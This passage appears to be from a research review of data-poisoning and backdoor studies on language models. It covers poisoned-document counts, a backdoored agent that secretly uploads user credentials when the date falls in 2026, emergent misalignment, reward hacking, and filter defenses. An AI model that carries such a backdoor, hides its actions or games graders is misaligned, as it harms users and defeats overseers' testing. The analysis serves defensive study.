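| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

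For the largest model, the attack's success rate fell from 20.0% to 1.4% as the poisoned share of the corpus fell from 0.1% to 0.0005%. The 20.0% figure exaggerates the drop because it was the highest of three runs at that share, which averaged 10.5%. The corpus stayed the same size, so the number of poisoned examples also fell by a factor of 200, and the comparison cannot show whether the number or the share mattered.

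The rate was higher at 2,500 documents than at 50,000, but the difference is only about 14 versus 8 out of 1,000 requests, which chance could easily produce even without variation between training runs. Even a rate of 1.4% is evidence that the model learned something, because the command contains a specific address that clean models never produced. The command appeared in about 22 of 32,000 attempts.

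At 20.0%, the successes were also unevenly distributed. The same run produced the command in 3.96% of single attempts. If every request had that chance each time, the share with at least one success in 32 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.0396)^32 ≈ 73%

The actual figure of 20.0% means that a minority of requests set off the backdoor repeatedly while most never did. A tester who knew the trigger but tried it on only a few requests could easily miss the backdoor.

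The runs with 50,000 documents come closest to a test of a constant count, because the corpus grew with the model. The results were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, which fit neither a constant count nor a constant share. The 20.8% result is especially odd because the same size of model had about ten times as many poisoned documents in the experiments at 0.1%, on a larger corpus, and none of those three runs exceeded 9.4%. With one run per row and so much variation between runs, these results are not enough to decide between a constant count and a constant share.

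The attack never succeeded with 250 documents, the number that was enough for gibberish, including in the two runs in the table and three that used the file path as the trigger, one for each model size. This is consistent with the findings of Souly and colleagues, whose documents were about eight times as long. Their 250 documents contained about as much text as 2,100 of the shorter ones, but even 2,500 short documents had almost no effect on the agents. The tests also differed in difficulty. The agents had to produce an exact command after three stages of clean post-training, whereas the gibberish test accepted any disordered text and took place during pretraining. The document count that stays constant for one behavior may not apply to another, and a more demanding behavior may need many more documents.

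### False medical claims

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a widely used collection of training text, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, even without a trigger.

Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes the researchers' finding that 2,000 false articles about vaccines, which made up a million of 100 billion training tokens, led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. Its headline describes the whole model as compromised, which is too strong for an increase of that size. But the additional errors can reach anyone who asks about vaccines, whereas a backdoor affects only people whose input contains the trigger.

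Standard medical benchmarks did not distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones. Alber and colleagues instead checked the models' answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. This caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. The F1 score combines recall and precision as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

so precision was about 80% in the test, and it would be lower if harmful answers were rarer in normal use. Checking answers avoids having to find the 2,000 articles, but the check has to run for as long as the model is in use.

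For false claims, the share of false articles in the corpus may matter more than their number. Unlike a rare trigger, vaccines are a common subject in clean text, so a larger corpus contains more correct articles about them. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the same effect would require 200,000 false articles if it depends on the share, but 2,000 if it depends on the number. The vaccine figures come from a corpus of one size, so they do not show which is correct.

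### A reply that never appears in the data

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, taught models to associate a secret prompt with a secret reply that appeared nowhere in the training text. They wanted to let a dataset's owner check whether someone had trained a model on it. They trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 5 or 10 billion tokens, less than 0.005% of which were poison.

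Bouaziz and colleagues' test is much more lenient than checking whether the model gives the secret reply. For each token of the reply, it checks whether the correct token is among the model's 20 most likely choices, out of a vocabulary of 49,136. For a model that never saw the poison, the chance of this is about 0.04% per token. The largest model had four secret replies of five tokens each. They report that an unpoisoned model would match this model's result with a probability of about 10^−55, which corresponds to roughly 17 of the 20 tokens being among the top choices. The owner can therefore be practically certain that the model saw the data, but not that it would normally write the secret reply.

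At a poison share of 0.001%, the method still had an effect on the one secret the researchers tested. They varied the share but did not test whether a fixed amount of poison still works as the corpus grows. They also found that larger models were more sensitive, but the largest model trained on twice as much text as the others, so it saw twice as much poison at the same share.

Searching the corpus for the secret reply would find nothing, but a standard quality filter rated every poisoned text as low quality. Because the filter scores each document separately, the poison's small share of the corpus did not help it get through. Bouaziz and colleagues had not tried to make the texts look natural, and they don't report how much clean text the filter would discard.

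### How far the constant count extends

The experiments used documents of very different lengths, so their amounts are easier to compare in tokens. The figures below give the smallest amount that had a clear effect and the largest amount under it that did not. A dash means there is no such amount to report.

| Planted behavior | Training tokens | Poisoned tokens with an effect | Poisoned tokens without a clear effect |
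|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, tested after post-training | 100 billion | 1 million | 100,000 |
| Gibberish, tested during pretraining | 6 to 260 billion | 420,000 | 168,000 |
| Attacker's command, 4-billion-parameter agent | 100 billion | 500,000 (rare symbols) | 50,000 (file path) |
| Vaccine misinformation | 100 billion | 1 million | – |
| Secret reply | 5 or 10 billion | 50,000 to 100,000 | – |

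The two gibberish experiments agree well, although one team set the share of poisoned data and the other set the number of poisoned documents. The rows are not equally strong evidence, because what counts as an "effect" ranges from reliable gibberish to a command that appeared in response to 1.4% of requests.

Only the second row comes from an experiment that held the count fixed over a wide range of corpus sizes and repeated every run. In that experiment, the number of documents needed was more than 100 and at most 250 for both the smallest and the largest corpus, so it could have grown by a factor of at most 2.5 while the corpus grew by a factor of 43. This rules out growth in proportion to the corpus size or its square root, but not growth in proportion to roughly its fourth root.

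The evidence that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough to cause language switching comes from a single model with 6.9 billion parameters and at most a fourfold difference in earlier clean training. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they poisoned models during fine-tuning. None of these studies has shown that a constant number is enough in pretraining for commands issued by agents, repeated prompts, false claims or secret replies.

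The pool of text for Olmo 3 was about 36 times as large as the largest corpus in the gibberish experiment. If the number of poisoned documents needed grew with the fourth root of corpus size, poisoning a corpus as large as Olmo 3's pool would take about 600 documents, or roughly 0.00001% of its tokens.

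## Experiments that mix poisoned and clean data during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained model to a task by training it further, usually on thousands of examples rather than the billions of tokens used in pretraining. A run is cheap enough that researchers can repeat it many times and vary the poisoned and clean data separately, which few can afford to do in pretraining. In these experiments, adding clean data left some planted behaviors unchanged, confined others to particular situations, and made a few much stronger.

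### When the count decides

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's chatbot Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. In the poisoned examples, the model complied with a harmful request followed by the trigger. The researchers mixed these with clean examples, which were either ordinary instructions or harmful requests that lacked the trigger and were refused. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

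Almost all of the added data were ordinary instructions. The number of refusals always equaled the number of poisoned examples, so this experiment does not show what happens when clean examples that directly contrast with the poisoned ones outnumber them.

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The poisoned examples were questions with the trigger and a German answer. Every clean example showed the same task without the trigger, with the answer in English. At all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

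The researchers also searched for a formula that fits the results. For Llama, with n examples in total and b of them poisoned, they obtained

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−(0.86^b))

Under this formula, a dataset of 100,000 examples requires only three or four more poisoned examples than a dataset of 1,000 to reach the same success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit equally well over the range they tested.

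The number of poisoned examples needed depends on how the model is trained. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the learning rate fell by a factor of 16. The order of the training data also matters. The number needed stayed nearly constant when poisoned examples were scattered at random through the data. When they all came at the start, training on the clean examples that followed weakened the backdoor, and after 100,000 clean examples the attack success rate was close to zero.

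In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba that they fine-tuned to work as an agent. The agent does its job normally, but when the date in its instructions falls in 2026, it also issues a command that uploads the user's credentials and does not mention this in its reply. Across 161 runs, the researchers varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if the attack success rate was at least 90%.

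No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a model with the poisoned behavior, even when poison made up almost half of the training set. The behavior became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. Chance had a large effect near the threshold. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, differing only in the random seed, ended with attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Their training losses, which measure how well a model fits its training data, were nearly identical.

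Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters and their share of the data does not, partly because the backdoor did not install steadily more often as the share rose. That is a weak argument, because chance could easily explain the dip from 22 of 48 runs with a poison share of 25% to 35% to 6 of 17 runs with a share of 35% to 45%. Overall, the backdoor installed more often at higher shares, from none of the 18 runs below 15% to all four above 65%. The threshold at 750 poisoned examples is better evidence, but the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so it would be hard to see if the number needed rose slowly with the amount of clean data.

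In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for data that covertly gave a model a liking for Catholicism: the share of poisoned examples, rather than their number, predicted the effect. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. The preference had no trigger, so the clean examples showed the model's usual behavior in the same situations where the poison was supposed to work.

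### When dilution hides the effect

Clean data clearly affected when the credential-stealing agent misbehaved. The table covers only the runs in which fine-tuning installed the backdoor. The third column counts the runs in which the agent issued the command on at most 2% of requests that lacked the trigger.

| Clean examples | Runs with the backdoor | Runs that stayed quiet without the trigger | Median rate of the command without the trigger |
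|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

When the fine-tuning data contained few clean examples, the agent tried to steal credentials on almost every request, which any test would reveal. With more clean examples, it did so only when the year was 2026. The change occurred roughly when clean examples began to outnumber poisoned ones.

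The same thing can happen when nobody has chosen a trigger. Earlier research found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start giving harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. One proposed remedy is to mix in harmless data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested this in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) by fine-tuning two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations.

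The researchers asked the models eight questions, such as how to make a quick buck. For every mixture with up to 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. They then added an instruction to the same questions to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompts resemble the training data. With 20% insecure code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. With 90%, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%.

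Reducing insecure code from 90% of the mixture to 20% lowered the rate of misaligned answers by only about a tenth for GPT-4o and a little over a quarter for GPT-4.1. Models trained on 5% insecure code still gave some misaligned answers when asked for a Python string. The rates are averages across questions, and on a few questions GPT-4o gave the most misaligned answers at an intermediate share of insecure code and fewer when the share was higher.

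The cue can be a topic instead of a format. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on recipes that were poisonous if the dish contained fish or seafood and safe otherwise. After training on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Misalignment was less confined to the cue in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

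Clean data reduced misalignment more when it came after the insecure code than when it was mixed in. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations. With the Python instruction, 0.41% of this model's answers were misaligned, compared with 22.3% for the model trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code. The comparison is rough because the experiments were separate, but the result agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that a backdoor fades when all the poison comes first. The rate was still slightly above that of the original GPT-4o, which gave no misaligned answers to the same prompts.

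### When dilution strengthens the effect

Insecure code produces misaligned answers without any clean data, whereas Clarke and colleagues studied poison that has little or no effect by itself. In one experiment, they instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer in German and used it to generate lists of numbers. A model can pick up a trait from unrelated data written by a copy of itself that has the trait, which researchers call subliminal learning. When Qwen3-8B was trained on these lists, it answered a user named Michael in German only if clean lists were added. After training on the mixture, it never answered in German when the user had another name or none.

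Adding clean data also lengthens training, so Clarke and colleagues trained on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture took. The model still gave 0% of its answers in German. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, at most 4.0% of answers were in German, and these were about as common for unfamiliar names as for Michael. The effect did not require repeating any list, since one pass over 50,000 poisoned and a million clean lists produced a rate of 84.0%.

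When the researchers removed all names from the training data, the rate fell to 0% in each of nine settings, including some where it had been above 90%.

They also kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poison share. The rate was 0% with only clean lists, rose to 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and returned to 0% when all were. In a second set of runs with newly generated lists, the rate was only 36.7% when 30% were poisoned and peaked when 35% were, so the rise and fall is better established than the height of the peak.

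Subliminal learning normally requires both models to start from the same original model, so it might have been a special case. Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in three experiments that did not rely on subliminal learning. The table shows how often the planted behavior appeared in Qwen3-8B (first three rows) and in a small image classifier (last row).

| Planted behavior | Poisoned examples alone | Mixture | Rate with trigger, poison alone | Rate with trigger, mixture | Rate without trigger, mixture |
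|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 5,000 | 5,000 + 100,000 clean | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| 19th-century persona | 600 | 600 + 20,000 clean | 8.1% | 71.9% | at most 6.1% |
| Misaligned answers | 970 | 194 + 776 clean | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Classifying a digit as 7 | 500 | 500 + 9,000 clean | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |

For the persona, the poisoned examples were requests from a user named Michael to name a bird, answered with names from an 1838 book that are no longer in use. In the clean examples, other users made the requests and the answers were current names. Models trained on the mixture answered Michael's general questions as if they were living in the 19th century. Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, reached a rate of 77.3% with the same amounts of data. To check whether the longer training was responsible, the researchers trained Gemma for the same number of steps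 on a dataset of the same size with only 100 poisoned examples, and the rate was 7.7%.

The persona rates are probably too high. Another language model judged the answers, and when a person reviewed 220 that it had labeled 19th-century, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona. Many of the others contained scattered historical fragments. A stricter second reviewer accepted an even smaller share of a smaller sample. Even if the rates were halved, the increase would still be large.

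The misaligned answers came from training on reward hacking, in which a model follows a grading rule literally while ignoring its purpose. In one example, the grade for a definition depended on the proportion of technical keywords, and the answer was a list of keywords. Every poisoned example came with an instruction that passing the grading script was the only goal. Developers use such instructions, called inoculation prompts, hoping that the model will connect the bad behavior with the instruction and behave well when the instruction is absent.

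All the reward-hacking datasets had 970 examples and every run took the same number of training steps, so the mixture contained only a fifth as many poisoned examples. Yet it more than doubled the rate of misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt. The researchers report the highest rate during each run, which inflates the figures a little. A model trained only on clean examples reached 5.4%, up from 4.3% before fine-tuning.

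In the digit experiment, Clarke and colleagues took a classifier that already recognized handwritten digits and fine-tuned it on images of 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the corner and were labeled 7. The data also included 2,000 correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The resulting classifier labeled nearly all images of 0 to 4 with the patch as 7, but also 83.5% of those without it. Adding correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch made the mistake depend on the patch, much as clean data did for the credential-stealing agent.

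With the same additional images, the classifier also made the mistake more often on patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which the poison had never included. The table shows the rates for these digits. They rose even though training length was fixed, which meant the classifier saw each poisoned image about eight times instead of 38. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead left the rate at 6.2%.

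### The task or the trigger

In the poisoned lists, the request for numbers and the name Michael always appear together, so the model can connect German with either one. Clarke and colleagues suggest that it normally connects German with the request, and that clean examples rule this out. They illustrate the idea with ridge regression, a statistical method that fits data while penalizing large coefficients.

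Let the full strength of the trait in the poisoned examples be 1. The model attributes an amount T of it to the task and an amount M to the trigger, in this case Michael's name. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, and leaving out random noise, ridge regression picks the T and M that minimize

n_p(1 − T − M)² + q n_c T² + aT² + cM²

The first term is the error on poisoned examples, which contain both the task and the trigger. The second is the error on clean examples, which contain the task but not the trait, so attributing any of the trait to the task is a mistake there. q ranges from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same task without the trigger. The last two terms penalize departures from the original model.

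The penalty for the task, a, is much smaller than the penalty for the trigger, c. The task shapes the whole prompt and response, while the trigger is only a name, so a much smaller coefficient on the task is enough to explain the same trait. At the minimum,

n_p(1 − T − M) = (a + q n_c)T = cM

and solving for M gives

M = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

The test questions mention Michael but do not ask for numbers, so only M affects the answers. The next table uses 5,000 poisoned examples, perfectly matched clean examples (q = 1), and the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500.

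| Clean examples | Attributed to the task (T) | Attributed to the trigger (M) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,500 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

Without clean data, the model associates nearly all of the trait with the task, so the test questions cannot reveal that part of it. Adding more poisoned examples does not change this, because every one contains both the task and the trigger. With 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, M is still 0.03.

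The last two rows suggest why Souly and colleagues saw so little effect from clean data. Once there are enough contrasting examples to rule out the task, M depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and adding more contrasting ones hardly changes it. Even their smallest language-switching dataset contained more than 800 contrasting examples, and in the experiment with harmful requests, every poisoned example was matched by a refusal. Clean data may therefore already have had most of its possible effect in both experiments.

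Measurements inside the model support the explanation. Clarke and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved the model's internal state in the direction associated with German. On their scale, instructing the original model to answer in German moved it by about 736. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone moved it by 100 when the user was Michael and 51 for other names, too little to change the language of the answers. Training on the mixture moved it by 600 for Michael and only about 30 for other names.

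The regression does not fit all the results. For a dataset of fixed size, it predicts a peak at a poison share of about √q / (1 + √q), or one half when the clean examples match perfectly. The observed peaks at 30% and 35% would require q to be about 0.2 or 0.3, which seems low for clean examples of the same task. The formula also caps M at a/(a + c), about 0.03, when there is no clean data. Yet Gemma learned to answer Michael in German from poisoned lists alone, reaching about 26% with 50,000 lists and 100% with 200,000.

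In another experiment, the number lists came from a model that Clarke and colleagues had trained to be misaligned toward Michael. Fine-tuning on 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists made 70% of answers to Michael misaligned, but using 150,000 poisoned and 150,000 clean lists made only 26% misaligned. According to the formula, increasing both amounts should have strengthened the effect.

The training method also affects the results, but the regression doesn't include it. Most of the language model experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and keeps the original ones unchanged. When the researchers trained all of Gemma's parameters instead, the German backdoor formed in all nine runs but later disappeared in six. With plain stochastic gradient descent, a simpler way of updating the parameters, it never formed. Clarke and colleagues did not test models larger than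 8 billion parameters. They also did not test pretraining, so nobody yet knows whether clean web text can strengthen poison in this way.

### Which clean data help

If clean examples work by providing contrast, they should help more the more they resemble the poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues tested this by replacing the clean data and keeping the poisoned examples the same. All results below are for Qwen3-8B.

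| Planted behavior | Clean data | Rate with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 19th-century persona | Modern names of the same birds | 60.1% |
| | Other modern bird names | 41.0% |
| | Old names still in use | 39.8% |
| | General instructions (separate runs) | at most 0.5% |
| Misaligned answers | The model's own answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| | General instructions | 9.7% |
| | Programming instructions | 8.8% |
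| | Science and logic questions | 7.6% |
| | Math word problems | 6.0% |
| Answering in German | Number lists | 33.6% |
| | Half number lists, half general instructions | 10.4% or 28.4% |
| | General instructions | 0% |

Modern names for the same birds isolate the difference between old and new most precisely. Correcting a few mistakes in the first list of these names raised the rate from 60.1% to 77.5%. Unrelated instructions had no such effect for the birds or the number lists.

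Mixing in general instructions slightly increased misaligned answers, from 6.7% with the poisoned data alone to 9.7%. The reward-hacking data consists of short, varied tasks, such as writing a poem or a function, so general instructions may be similar enough to provide some contrast. Math problems are less similar and did not increase misaligned answers.

Replacing half of the clean number lists with general instructions weakened the German backdoor but did not eliminate it. The backdoor rate was 28.4% when the original model had written the answers to those instructions and 10.4% when the answers came with the instruction dataset. A developer therefore cannot rely on unrelated data to remove the backdoor. Training on a suspicious dataset alone is also an unreliable test, because the backdoor may appear only when the dataset is mixed with similar clean data.

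The clean examples do not always have to be of good quality. Gemma answered in German 38% to 46% of the time with lists of random integers in the right format, compared with 88% to 98% with lists written by the original model. The same substitution had no consistent effect on Qwen3-8B.

### Why a minimum amount of poison remains

Clean examples can show that the task does not call for German, but they contain no information about Michael. In the regression, as the amount of matching clean data grows without limit, M approaches

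1 / (1 + c/n_p)

With the same illustrative value of c, this ceiling is 0.77 for 5,000 poisoned examples, 0.25 for 500 and 0.03 for 50. If the behavior appears only when M is large enough, it will not appear below some number of poisoned examples, however much clean data is used.

Clarke and colleagues found a minimum number of poisoned lists needed to affect Qwen3-8B. After training on 100,000 clean lists and 400 poisoned ones, the model never answered in German. It did so 18.0% of the time with 500 poisoned lists, 32.7% with 650 and 70.0% with 1,500. Increasing the number to 5,000 raised the rate only to 72.0%.

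Batch size may be part of the reason. These runs used batches of 128. When the researchers trained on 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists with batches of 16, 32 or 64, the model never answered in German. With batches of 128, it did so in one of three runs. With batches of 256, it did so in all three, though only 2% of the time in one of them. At this ratio, a batch of about 201 lists contains one poisoned list on average.

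This would also explain why too much clean data can weaken the effect again. With 500 poisoned lists and batches of 128, increasing the clean lists from 25,000 to 200,000 lowered the highest rates in two runs from 10% and 24% to 0% and 2%. But the effect doesn't strictly require one poisoned list per batch. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the highest rates stayed between 42% and 62% even with 400,000 clean lists, when batches contained an average of about half a poisoned list.

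Other backdoors formed with far fewer poisoned examples per batch. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on one example at a time, and in their pretraining runs nearly every poisoned document was probably the only poisoned one in its batch. Those examples showed the planted behavior directly, whereas a list of integers carries only a faint trace of the instruction to answer in German. A model may therefore need several such lists in the same batch before the trace stands out from random variation among them.

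## Tests of defenses that inspect documents, whole datasets or trained models

Many planted behaviors appear only after a model has seen some minimum number of poisoned examples. A filter can therefore protect a model without removing all the poison, provided that it leaves fewer examples than the behavior needs. If a corpus contains K poisoned documents and a filter catches them with recall r, the number left is

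K(1 − r)

The size of the corpus does not appear in this formula, and neither does precision.

### What a document filter leaves behind

The table shows the formula's results for a corpus of a billion documents. These results assume that the developer deletes everything the filter flags, and that the filter wrongly flags 1% of benign documents at 90% recall and 5% at 99% recall.

| Poisoned documents | Recall | Poisoned documents left | Benign documents lost | Precision |
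|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 90% | 25 | 10 million | 0.002% |
| 250 | 99% | 2.5 | 50 million | 0.0005% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 1,000 | 10 million | 0.09% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 100 | 50 million | 0.02% |

In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few to make a model write gibberish, and 250 were enough. By that standard, a filter with 90% recall would stop an attack that uses 250 documents, because it would miss only 25 of them, even though only about one in 44,000 of the documents it deletes is poisoned. If the attacker uses 10,000 documents, the filter's precision is 40 times higher, but it misses 1,000 poisoned documents, which is more than enough for the attack to work.

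If T is the largest number of poisoned documents that does no harm, the filter needs a recall of at least

1 − T/K

With T = 100, the required recall is 60% for 250 documents, 99% for 10,000 and 99.9% for 100,000. An attacker who expects a filter with 99% recall can plant 25,000 documents instead of 250 to compensate. Hu and colleagues conclude from their work on agents that filters need near-perfect recall, which is consistent with the formula when the attacker can plant a great deal of text. Their largest agent still issued the attacker's command on 1.4% of requests after training on 2,500 poisoned documents. A filter would have to remove 99.5% of about 500,000 poisoned documents to leave that many.

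If an effect depends on the share of poisoned documents, as in *Phantom Transfer*, the developer should divide the number of poisoned documents left after filtering by the size of the filtered dataset. Deleting 5% of the benign documents raises that share by about 5% in relative terms, a small effect compared with that of the filter's recall.

Average recall can mislead because one attacker's documents usually resemble each other, so a filter that catches 99% of a varied test collection might catch all 250 documents of one attack and none of another. *TraceGuard* (2026) compares filters on 19 poisoned collections of captioned images. Its proposed method caught 98.4% of the poisoned pairs on average and at least 90.0% in every collection, while wrongly removing 5.4% of clean pairs. Three other filters caught an average of 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4% of the poisoned pairs. Out of 10,000 poisoned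 pairs, the proposed method would miss 160 at its average recall and 1,000 at its lowest.

F1 scores can also mislead, because a filter that removes nearly all the poison can still score low if it deletes many clean examples. *ProtegoFed* (2026) describes a filter for models that several organizations train together without sharing their data. On one dataset its F1 score was only 79.12%, but its recall was 99.08%, which implies a precision of about 66%. The filter deleted roughly one clean example for every two poisoned ones and left less than 1% of the poison.

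*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) showed that training examples that are each benign can together teach a model to give harmful information, which limits what checks on single examples can catch.

### Filters for pretraining data

Most tests of filters at pretraining scale concern dangerous knowledge rather than backdoors. Dangerous knowledge is easier to filter because text about a dangerous subject uses that subject's vocabulary, whereas nobody knows in advance what a backdoor's documents will look like.

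In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon by filtering their training data. They flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. In one version of the filter they deleted every flagged document, and in another a small language model reviewed the flagged documents first. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens.

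The list flagged 34.5 million of about 410 million pretraining documents, or 8.42%. The researchers deleted all of these and filtered the data for the final phase of training in the same way. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the unwanted subject fell from 43% to 35% (guessing gives 25%), and on a version of the test without visible answer choices it fell from 36% to 24%. Average performance on general benchmarks barely changed, from 56.1% to 55.5%. When the researchers used the reviewing model in both phases, knowledge of the unwanted subject fell almost as far, and the general average was 57.4%. This more selective filter used 0.83% as much computing as the training run.

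The researchers report that the word list had a recall of 98.0% on scientific papers and on a language model's rewrites of them as lectures, exams and articles. Adding web documents to the test raised recall to 98.2%. However, those web documents came from ones the list had already flagged, so the test could not measure what the list misses on the web. The list's precision in the two tests was 58% and 44%, but it is probably much lower in the real corpus. With a stricter cutoff, the reviewing model removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents. If its judgments were right, about eight in nine of the documents the list flagged were harmless.

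A filter that keeps a model from learning a subject may not keep out a backdoor. Suppose the 3.9 million documents in that 0.94% were all relevant, and made up 98% of the relevant documents in the dataset. The word list would then have missed about 79,000. A model may learn little biology from so few documents among 410 million, but 79,000 is more than 300 times the number Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish.

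Anthropic tested a similar filter for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to the baseline of random guessing, while preserving useful capabilities. This is again a partial reduction in what a model knows, and it does not measure how many individual documents got through the filter.

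### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter must keep or delete a whole document, even when only one passage in it is harmful. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology. Their classifier scored each token in context. In one version, they ignored the model's errors on medical tokens during training, so that it did not learn to predict them. In the other, they also replaced those tokens with a placeholder, so that the model never saw them.

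In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did but reduced biology ability less. The researchers also trained models of other sizes, up to 1.8 billion parameters. They calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the largest filtered models did. It would need about one-thirtieth of the compute used to train the model with document filtering, and less than one seven-thousandth of that used to train the model with token replacement.

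The token classifier had an F1 score of 0.894 and the document classifier 0.941, but these scores measure different tasks. An F1 score of F is compatible with any recall from F/(2 − F) to 1, so the token classifier could have missed up to 19% of medical tokens, and the document classifier up to 11% of medical documents.

Rathi and Radford simulated classifier errors by randomly flipping some of the token classifier's labels. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and further increases mattered less. They could compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its cutoff and training a larger model on the remaining data. A lower cutoff catches more medical tokens but also discards more useful ones, so it made models of the same size worse at everything. They also warn that more capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

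In *DETER* (2026), the largest filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens of medical research text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Training that suppressed medical knowledge raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens, or 0.010% of the pretraining data. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted up to 300 million tokens of training on the unwanted subject. The subjects differ, though, and a model may learn to predict the style of medical papers well before it can answer questions about them. The 100,000 tokens were also concentrated in training after pretraining, so the result does not show what the same amount would do scattered through a corpus.

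*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes another way to handle documents that a classifier misses. The method reserves some of the model's parameters for the unwanted subject, and labeled documents on that subject can change only those parameters. Unlabeled documents on the same subject then mostly change those parameters too, and the developer can disable them after training. The method needs labeled examples, which a developer does not have for an unknown backdoor.

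How much a developer loses by deleting benign text depends on how much computing power it has. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares models trained on ordinary web text with models trained on the parts selected by standard quality filters. With enough computing power, training on the full pool gave better results than using any filter tested. Losing 50 million good documents may therefore hurt a well-funded developer that is running out of text. These results do not justify leaving poison in, because the experiments concerned low-quality text, and the paper notes that someone could write false content that looks just like high-quality text.

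### Spectral signatures

A corpus-level defense can use the resemblance between poisoned examples that makes a document filter's recall so unpredictable. Tran and colleagues introduced a widely used method of this kind in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). They developed it for image classifiers, and it works as follows:

1. Train a model on the suspicious dataset.
2. For all examples with a given label, record the model's internal representation, a list of numbers from one of its later layers.
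3. Subtract the average representation for that label.
4. Find the direction in which the results vary most, using singular value decomposition.
5. Score each example by the square of its position along that direction.
6. Delete the highest-scoring examples, somewhat more than the largest number of poisoned ones expected, and train again.
7. Do the same for every label before the final training run.

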